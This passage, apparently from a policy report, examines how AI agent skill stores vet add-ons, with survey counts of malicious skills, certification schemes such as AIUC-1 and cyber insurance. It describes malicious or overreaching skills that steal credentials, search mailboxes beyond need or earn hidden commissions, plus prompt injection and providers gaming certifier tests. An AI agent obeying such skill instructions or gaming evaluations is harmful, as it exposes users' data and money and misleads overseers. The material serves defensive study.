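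A skill gives an agent no new access, but it can direct how the agent uses the access it already has. Suppose the car owner has connected her mailbox and then installs a skill that posts advertisements. The skill could include an instruction to search her mail, which posting an advertisement doesn't require. Her one approval carries over to later sessions and usually still applies if the author changes the instructions. The damage a bad skill can do therefore depends heavily on the agent that runs it. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on one Anthropic service but with all the user's privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation there.

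### How the main stores vet add-ons

ClawHub is the store for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. At the start of 2026, anyone with an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site for sharing code, could publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a much fuller process. VirusTotal, the antivirus service that researchers used to check Chrome extensions, looks for known malware. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, looks for risky instructions and excessive access. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then uses a language model to weigh these results and judge whether the listing's contents fit its description. Each listing gets a status, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and a separate risk level for how much power it would have if used as intended. Users can also report a listing, and ClawHub can hide it or ban its author, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation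 and Account Safety*.

ClawHub lets users decide whether to install a listing marked "Review". It advises them to read the findings and install "only content you understand and trust", which is little help to users who can't understand the content.

OpenAI does more before it lists an add-on, which it calls a plugin. Developers must verify their identity, and plugins go through automated scans and human review. Many plugins connect ChatGPT to a server that the developer runs, and for these, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires five test tasks that the plugin should complete and three that it should refuse. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting passwords or government identity numbers, and require accurate labels on any tool that can delete or change things. These rules are demanding, but they don't show how often reviewers catch developers who break them.

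OpenAI also scans each connected server daily after publication and holds back new or altered tools until they pass automated checks. But its *Remote MCP server review requirements* let developers change the results a tool returns without another review, as long as the tool still works as described. For example, a pricing plugin could return accurate estimates during review and low ones a month later.

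Other stores publish less. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which covers skills for software engineering, compared the stores' evaluation methods. It found that SkillHub scores skills on six qualities, including security and practicality, while SkillsMP gives no evaluation data for its listings. Much of the research below uses SkillsMP.

### Counts of vulnerable and malicious skills

The first large survey took place in December 2025, about two months after skills appeared. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two stores, SkillsMP and skills.rest. After removing duplicates, very short files and others they couldn't use, they scanned the remaining 31,132 with fixed rules and language models. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of those scanned.

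In that figure, "vulnerability" covers deliberate theft, careless programming and habits that might lead to harm, such as relying on outside software without fixing which version to use. In 5.2% of skills, the scanner found more serious patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice. On hand-labelled examples, 86.7% of the scanner's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel out and the true share is about 27%, but the scanner would still have mislabelled many individual skills.

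*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller number from a stricter test. The researchers took a snapshot of 98,380 skills from the same two stores in January 2026. They used pattern-matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, and 762 did something that called for a closer look. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the snapshot. One was a calculator that gave its author control of the user's computer. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the 157.

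The 157 malicious skills are a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that looked harmless, and each test run lasted at most a minute. Still, a malicious rate of 5.2% would have meant about 5,100 such skills in the snapshot. The stores removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. This supports the researchers' labels and shows that the stores would act on good evidence, although outsiders had to find it.

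ClawHub had a much worse problem within weeks. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, counted at least 1,184 malicious skills in the store's history by 5 February 2026. All came from 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067 of them. The skills posed as useful tools and could lead to the theft of saved passwords, private files and cryptocurrency. ClawHub removed most of them, but 60 were still available when Antiy published its count. Those 60 had been downloaded 14,285 times, though nobody knows how many of the downloads led to a theft.

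Because so few accounts were responsible, checking publishers might have prevented much of this campaign with less work than inspecting every skill. OpenAI requires a verified identity, which makes it harder to return under a new name after a ban, though it doesn't prove that someone is honest.

### Harmless intent, dangerous access

These surveys mostly looked for faulty or hostile skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) also measured how much of the agent's existing authority each skill draws on. An honest skill can still give an agent reasons to run commands, open private files and contact outside servers.

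The team examined 6,309 skill listings, 3,947 from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, between 28 July and 25 August. A language model read every file in each listing and recorded signs of malice separately from the skill's capabilities. The team also ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment, whether or not they looked suspicious. A model from a different company assessed what happened in most of these runs.

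Half the listings had evidence that they could run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on a computer. About 35% could read files, 31% could change files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could use passwords or other credentials. The scan judged only 5.4% malicious or suspicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were tools openly offered for attacking or testing computer systems.

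Pandey and colleagues also gave each listing an exposure level, which reflects how far its capabilities reach and whether features such as acting autonomously could make the harm worse.

| Exposure level | Judged benign | Judged suspicious or malicious | Share judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 127 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 188 | 75% |
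| All listings | 5,971 | 338 | 95% |

A store that rejected every malicious and suspicious listing would remove 338 and pass the other 5,971. Of those it passed, 1,306 would have high or critical exposure, four times as many as it rejected at those levels. Most of the 1,306 are probably not malicious, so passing them isn't a failure of the malice check. But a skill written in good faith can still do serious harm if it has broad access and its author makes a mistake, a thief takes over the author's account, or a prompt injection reaches the agent while it is using the skill.

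*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes two ClawHub skills that show why the distinction matters. One copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an account that is already logged in. SkillSpector gave it the highest possible risk score, while ClawHub gave it a clean verdict, which was reasonable because the skill was open about what it did. The other, a television remote control from a well-known OpenClaw developer, also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram, without clearly disclosing this or controlling who could send them. ClawHub marked it suspicious. Its author meant no harm, but a user would be unlikely to expect a remote control to accept commands through Telegram.

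### Why declared permissions don't help much

Authors could help by declaring what their skills can do, and the format has a field for listing tools. Pandey and colleagues could read the header in 6,061 listings, but only 770 of those used the field. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't appear to need, and some did both. The list matched the skill in 22%.

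The 59% does not necessarily show widespread dishonesty, because the field was poorly suited to this purpose from the start. The field lists tools that the agent may use without asking, and in Claude Code the agent can still use tools that aren't listed. A careful author might leave out shell commands so that the agent keeps asking before it runs one. An overlong list may be more dangerous than an incomplete one, because it removes permission prompts. Authors also can't use the field to declare access to credentials, which is one of the things a reviewer would most want to know.

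Authors on ClawHub filled in the field nearly twice as often as those on SkillsMP, but 88% of ClawHub's lists were incomplete, compared with 31% of SkillsMP's. A store that rewarded authors just for filling in the field could therefore get more declarations without getting better information.

### How far to trust the October results

The sample doesn't represent either store. Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. A model inferred the capabilities from the files, and one test session exercises only part of a skill. Half the listings appeared able to run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in 12 do so. That figure may include commands that the testing agent would have run anyway.

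Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which builds and runs the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Metano would benefit if stores decided they needed this kind of scan. The team won't release the full scan results. It had not finished checking the flagged listings by hand, so nobody knows how many of the 338 were false alarms. When it rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict.

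The check for missed threats is better. Reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings that the scan had judged benign and found no threats, which puts the miss rate among such listings below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. But 2.1% of 5,971 is 125, so the scan could still have missed up to about 125 malicious listings, compared with the 206 it found. Quite large errors in either direction would not change the main result, that far more skills have broad access than show signs of malice, but they might change the exact ratio of four to one.

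### Whether vetting improved during 2026

ClawHub clearly improved its procedures. It began screening skills with VirusTotal after the February campaign, added NVIDIA's scanner in June, and by July was showing how much power a skill has separately from its audit status. Pandey and colleagues' complaint that stores check only whether a skill is hostile is therefore too strong in ClawHub's case.

It is harder to tell whether fewer malicious skills now reach users. The table includes Koi Security's early audit of ClawHub, as reported by Koc and colleagues, and a June scan from *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

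| Date | Store | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SkillsMP, skills.rest | 31,132 | Patterns that strongly suggest malice | 5.2% |
| January 2026 | SkillsMP, skills.rest | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| February | ClawHub | 2,857 | Koi Security's findings | 12% |
| May | ClawHub | 67,453 | ClawHub's own automated verdict | 0.3% |
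| June | Three stores | 134,934 | Concealed harmful content | 0.06% |
| July–August | SkillsMP, ClawHub | 6,309 | Metano's automated verdict | 3.3% |

The shares vary so much with the definition that they can't show a trend across stores. ClawHub's fall from 12% to 0.3% is encouraging, and it probably reflects both the removals and the store's rapid growth. But the lower figure comes from ClawHub's own software and excludes anything that software missed.

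Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One had passed its audit despite closely resembling skills from the February campaign. Another was still available in mid-May, although a different security company had exposed it in March. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases don't show how often ClawHub misses malicious skills, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such threats, but leaving a skill up for two months after a public warning is a serious lapse.

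One of the five closely resembled the car dealer's pricing add-on. It offered to compare banks and brokers, but sent users through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could also change the recommended products at any time after installation. Users would have seen only what looked like expert advice, not the commission or the changes.

Large campaigns have also continued. Li and colleagues cite one that stole credentials from software developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 before anyone disrupted it. Some of those installations were on automated systems, so the campaign probably affected fewer people than that.

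### What a store would need to check

No single scanner is enough. In ClawHub's data from May, at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but for 82% of those skills the other two did not. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector was much better at finding skills with too much access, and flagged 75% of those that ClawHub called suspicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, point out that ClawHub's final verdicts came from a language model rather than human reviewers, so the figures show how much the scanners disagree but not which of them was right.

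A store also can't rely on warning users about every powerful skill. ClawHub judged 37.8% of its skills suspicious, and users would soon stop reading warnings that appeared on so many listings. Pandey and colleagues suggest prioritizing dangerous combinations. In their sample, 397 listings could both use credentials and send data out, and 628 combined private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

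Reviewing the second group by hand would be affordable for a large company. If the same 10% share applied to the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May, reviewers would have about 6,700 to check. At half an hour each, that would take two people roughly a year, not counting updates. They would mainly need to judge whether each skill's purpose justifies its access. A skill that answers buyers' emails needs all three abilities, but one that looks up car prices does not need the owner's mailbox. The store could pass that judgement to the agent's provider, which could then block access to the mailbox whenever the pricing skill is in use, without having to ask the owner.

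Approval should also apply only to the version that the store examined. Of the 2,871 listings in the October study that relied on other software, 99% left the version of at least one component unfixed, so somebody else could change what the skill does without its author's involvement. A store could require fixed versions and rescan whenever one changes. That wouldn't cover code running on a developer's own server. The store would have to keep sending the server test requests and comparing the answers, preferably without the developer knowing which requests were tests.

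Removing a listing only prevents new installations. Copies of a skill stay on the computers of people who already have it, as Li and colleagues note, and the agent may keep following its instructions. Chrome can disable extensions that are already installed, but a store could do the same with skills only if the agents that use them supported it.

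## Field trials and records of certification

A store that reviews add-ons also has an interest in offering them. Certification gives the checking to an outside body, and users can look for its mark without understanding the tests behind it. But most certifiers earn their income from the companies they judge, and evidence from other markets shows that this can have bad results.

### What a mark is worth

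Some standards cover a product, such as requiring a kettle to switch itself off, and others cover a company's procedures, such as requiring it to keep records of complaints. A company with good procedures can still sell a bad product. The company seeking certification usually chooses and pays the auditor who collects the evidence. Certificates commonly last one to three years, often with smaller checks in between.

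A certification mark is evidence that an agent is safe only if safe agents get it at a higher rate than unsafe ones. Suppose 90% of agents are safe. If half of the safe agents and a tenth of the unsafe ones have the mark, about 98% of marked agents are safe. But the makers of unsafe agents may be more eager to apply, since they gain more from looking safe. If 60% of unsafe agents get the mark and the share of safe agents with it stays at half, only about 88% of marked agents are safe, compared with 92% of unmarked ones, and a buyer would do better to choose an unmarked agent.

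### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

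Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Payment | Agreed with the plant, about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees from a central fund |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
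| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas. The colleges repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, low enough to pass but not low enough to raise suspicion. Of the colleges' readings, 19% fell in that range.

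Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

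The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings just above the limit. Polluters seem to have responded to more accurate reports mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

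The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and costs at $1,300. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for instance if auditors began colluding with the people who checked them.

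Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. But the state had still not introduced on-site rechecking in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Duflo and colleagues had argued that the parts depended on each other, since a plant could still bribe an auditor whose work nobody checked. Nobody has tested Gujarat's version in the same way as the full package.

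### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

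Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% (50 of 924) of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The higher rate among sites with the seal is the adverse selection that Akerlof's theory predicts. One company with the seal made advertising software that could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver.

Some of the difference could come from the kind of site that applied, since a site with sign-up forms and downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman compared only such sites, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant. Sites could also fail the tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how much email a site sent. But few users would have known that, and many probably took the seal to mean that a business was generally honest.

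TRUSTe rarely acted after awarding a site its seal. Edelman cites only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe also received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no changes in response. The quality of its members declined too. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 listed in January 2006 did. The early members' good reputation may have made the seal more attractive to worse sites.

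TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings when Edelman first circulated them. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. These figures show that applying took some effort, but not that sites with seals were safer than sites without them.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, so the penalty may well have cost TRUSTe less than doing the reviews.

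### The certified PIP implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) caused much greater harm by passing off cheap industrial silicone as medical gel in its breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met European safety rules.

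TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but it held that a certifier had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

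After a ruling against it in 2018, TÜV called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). But the amount of approved gel that PIP bought clearly did not match the number of implants it sold, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) records that a lower court had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed inconsistencies in the stock records at an audit in November 2004. If TÜV had noticed them, the implants might have left the market more than five years earlier.

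The certificate also gave the women no reliable way to get compensation. A French court ordered TÜV to pay damages in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In 2024 that court was still ruling on whether the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

### Underwriters Laboratories and restaurant grades

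Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has a much better reputation. It began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers funded the engineer William Merrill to test electrical equipment. The insurers had good reason to want accurate tests because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers now pay UL, but its inspectors still visit factories unannounced to check that the goods match the sample that passed. American workplace rules and many local electrical codes require equipment certified by UL or a recognised competitor, so a manufacturer that loses its certification can lose much of its market.

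UL's long record is weaker evidence than a trial because wiring, building codes and fire services also improved over the same period, which makes UL's contribution hard to isolate.

Restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles County once seemed to offer stronger evidence. From 1998, restaurants had to display a grade, usually A, B or C, based on inspections by county staff. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

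The health finding has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell by similar amounts in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores are also ambiguous, because inspectors may have become more generous once losing an A could drive away customers. The cards are still useful evidence that people will respond to a simple grade when they are choosing where to eat, even if they know nothing about kitchen hygiene.

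### Why some schemes work better

| Scheme | Who pays | What the checker examines | Checks after approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | Emissions, though often not fully | Very few | 29% of readings falsely reported as within limits |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A central fund | Emissions | Random, unannounced | False reports down about 80% |
| TRUSTe | The website | Mostly the site's own account of its practices | Many missed | Certified sites less trustworthy |
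| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturing process | Audits, with no general duty to make surprise visits | Fraud continued for years |
| UL | The manufacturer | A sample of the product | Unannounced factory visits | Good reputation, effect hard to measure |
| Hygiene cards | Mainly the county and restaurant fees | The kitchen | Repeated inspections | Customers responded, health benefit not confirmed |

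It is risky for a certifier to take payment from the companies it reviews, but that can't be the whole explanation, because manufacturers pay UL too. BBBOnLine, a competitor of TRUSTe, also charged websites up to $7,000 a year. It examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, which is too few to be sure the stricter checks helped. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

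The better schemes examined the product or behaviour itself, kept checking it, sometimes without warning, and attached consequences to a bad result. PIP's certifier concentrated on the process and missed the industrial-grade silicone, while TRUSTe relied heavily on what website operators said about themselves. Six schemes are too few to rank these features, but the Gujarat trial shows that changing an auditor's incentives can change what the same auditor reports.

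### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. The company's investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). The standard has 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies meet them.

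According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks, invented answers and unsafe use of tools. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another firm that audits against the standard, says the auditor must look at the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The full audit takes place once a year and the technical tests at least once a quarter.

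This is a considerable improvement on TRUSTe, because testers attack the agent itself and test it again later. Fieldguide (2026), which holds the certificate and makes software for accounting and advisory firms, says certification involves thousands of test scenarios. But a buyer also needs to know how many of those scenarios the agent failed and how serious the failures were.

AIUC-1's governance is less reassuring. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that vendors can buy once certified. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and each vendor chooses among them, much as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors under the usual system. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money on bad agents. The strength of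 that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

AIUC also helps companies prepare for the tests it runs. This may make agents safer, but it is awkward for AIUC to fail an agent that its own staff have said is ready.

Zeltser is also concerned about the scope of certification. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to include. A company could certify an agent that answers customers' questions and advertise the mark beside another agent that spends their money. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results. A company's security team can do that, but an individual user is very unlikely to.

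The known certificate holders are mostly business products. Besides Fieldguide, they include UiPath, which sells automation software to companies and used Schellman as its auditor. Little information is available about consumer agents. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry on OpenAI's earlier consumer agent, lists the agent's compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT".

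The Gujarat reforms could be adapted to agents fairly directly. Providers would pay fixed fees into a common fund, which would assign auditors at random. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning, and auditors whose results matched the repeat tests would earn more. Finding out whether certified agents cause less harm would still require a comparison like Edelman's, with certified and uncertified agents facing the same tests.

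### ISO/IEC 42001 and American standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, covers how a company manages AI. It requires the company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and keep improving its procedures. Accredited outside bodies can certify a company against it, usually for three years with a surveillance audit each year. Zeltser notes that the standard does not target how an agent behaves.

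The certificate can therefore outlast any particular model. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and has replaced its main models several times since. This is reasonable for a management standard, because a company with sound procedures ought to assess each new model before release. But the user can't infer from the certificate that the current model resists prompt injection, just as TÜV's approval of PIP's process did not show what was in the implants.

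The United States has guidance for AI but few standards that a company can be certified against. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal standards agency NIST, has no direct certification path, and neither does NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose subjects include agents' security and identity. Standards on these subjects could eventually give certifiers a common test that none of them owns.

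Some American proposals would license private organisations to verify AI developers. Connecticut has created a pilot under which the state may approve up to five. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Licensing could exclude incompetent verifiers, but licensed auditors in Gujarat still under-reported pollution when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

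### Certifying an agent that keeps changing

An appliance sold in June is normally the same design that a laboratory tested in January, but an agent may change within a month, as Dots did in November 2026. If a provider changes its model every month and a certifier tests it every quarter, two out of three versions are never tested.

A certificate could lapse whenever the model changed. Buyers would then know exactly what it covered, but popular agents would seldom have one, and providers might delay security fixes to keep theirs. Certifying only the company's procedures avoids these problems but leaves the new model's behaviour untested. A better compromise would be to keep the certificate provisionally valid after a change and have software retest the agent within days.

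A certifier retesting an agent needs enough cases to detect whether it has become worse. If the old version fails 1% of tests and the new one fails 2%, the certifier would need to run about 2,300 tests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 tests on each. At an assumed $1 per simulated task, the larger set would cost $23,500 per version, which Meta could easily afford but most add-on authors could not.

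The tests also have to resemble the agent's work. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Bo Li describes a platform that gives agents simulated websites, computers and tools, and then attacks them. Li's team lists the risks separately for each field, because an action that is harmless in one can do serious harm in another. Once the tests included about 15 automated attack methods, adding more did not greatly increase the number of successful attacks. This suggests that a standard set of attacks could cover a good deal, though the result is weak evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet.

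The provider would have to notify the certifier of changes to the agent's instructions, tools, default permissions or supervisory agent, as well as changes to the model. A new default that let an agent email documents without asking could do more damage than a slightly worse model.

The certifier should run some tests from ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors would arrive and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a provider that routes tasks among several models could send a certifier's tasks to its best one. Tests from ordinary accounts would still miss harms that depend on a real user's history, so the certifier would also need a sample of the agent's actions for real users, with their consent.

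More frequent data won't help unless someone acts on it. J-PAL describes a later trial in Surat, Gujarat, where 344 factories had monitors that sent live emissions readings. Researchers randomly assigned half the factories to a market that required them to hold permits for their pollution. Those factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others, which also had monitors but stayed under the usual rules.

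For agents, the consequence could be losing access, as Zhang and Xu propose. The car marketplace could check the certificate automatically at each login and refuse the agent if it had lapsed, so the owner would not have to follow the test results. But if the agent lost its certificate halfway through a sale, the owner might be unable to answer a buyer, so the provider would need a way to return her to the last version that passed.

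## Insurance market records and simulations

A certifier keeps its fee even if it approves a bad agent, but an insurer has to pay for the harm its policy covers. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to check its customers' precautions. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers do so, and the record of insurance against hacking gives both sides some support.

### How an insurer can oversee its customers

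Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. A shorter version for the Cato Institute describes the methods insurers use. An insurer asks applicants about their precautions and may send an inspector. It can refuse to cover a company that lacks a certain safeguard, or charge careful customers less. Car insurers, for example, often cut premiums by 20% for owners who installed a device for tracing stolen cars. Insurers also give advice, and some that cover manufacturers review product designs and warnings.

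The insurer can check again after a loss and refuse to pay if the customer lied on the application. This makes screening cheaper, because the insurer can accept most answers as given and investigate only the customers who claim. A provider that falsely said it had a supervisory agent might have no cover for the loss. But if that provider had no money of its own, the refusal would leave the harmed users without compensation.

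Other legal scholars consider this view of insurers far too optimistic. Insurance can make customers less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a company causes $100,000 of harm a year without insurance, $130,000 under a policy with no conditions, and $110,000 under a policy with strict ones. The conditions prevent $20,000 of harm, but the company still causes $10,000 more than it did uninsured. The critics argue that insurers' precautions almost always offset only part of the harm that insurance adds.

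Their argument is weaker for those who can't pay for the harm they cause, such as many add-on authors. They take too little care even without insurance, so an insurer's conditions could make them more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this inability to pay among the distortions to consider when judging whether insurance reduces harm. But such authors rarely want insurance, so a store or the law would have to require it.

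One encouraging case comes from American anaesthetists, whose malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though monitoring equipment also improved over those years, so the decline was not all due to the insurers. The paper's lead author works for AIUC, which has an interest in such success stories.

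### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers businesses against hacking and data breaches. It is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents because the risks change quickly and many customers depend on the same software.

For a long time, cyber insurers required little of their customers. *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes research which found that competition weakened insurers' risk assessments and kept security procedures out of their contracts. An insurer with strict conditions could lose customers to one with a shorter application form. Policies did pay for outside experts after an attack, perhaps because insurers thought this worked better than prevention or because the cost was easier to claim for.

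A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, pushed premiums up suddenly in 2020 and 2021. Insurers have since largely agreed on some minimum safeguards. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have reduced the surge by agreeing on such requirements sooner. That is plausible, since a stolen password is less useful to a thief who also needs the phone, but it is a judgement, not a measured effect.

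Prices then fell again. Using state regulators' figures, Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* that American cyber insurance rates had dropped for eight quarters in a row by early 2026. Over 2025, losses rose from 48.7% of premiums to 53%. PLUS (2025), an association for people who insure professional liability, warned that many insurers were charging less than their own calculations supported and accepting more risk than they wanted.

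Insurers still set conditions for cover, however. Rosanes (2026), in *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions*, found that underwriters were demanding documents where they had once accepted a questionnaire. The insurance broker Lockton similarly reports that insurers increasingly treat specific safeguards and a plan for responding to attacks as minimum requirements for cover. Falling prices may therefore weaken the reward for doing more than the minimum while leaving the minimum in place.

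It is much harder to tell whether the conditions reduce losses. Claims rose by 20% in 2025, but the number of policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The drop could mean that customers became safer, or only that the new ones were smaller businesses with less to steal. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without a condition, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors. Insurers have some of the necessary data but were slow to share it. Several large ones did not form a company to pool their records until 2021.

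Insurers also bear only part of the harm. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that policies cover 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. Such an insurer has too little reason to pay for precautions, as does a store that bears only 10% of its users' losses.

Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, might be able to stop competition from weakening the conditions in insurers' policies. They receive about half of all cyber premiums, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that they set underwriting standards for the market. If the main reinsurers refused to back policies that didn't require a certain safeguard, an insurer would gain little by dropping the requirement. But reinsurers compete too, and S&P describes ample capacity and softening terms in the reinsurance market as well.

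### Cover for agents in late 2026

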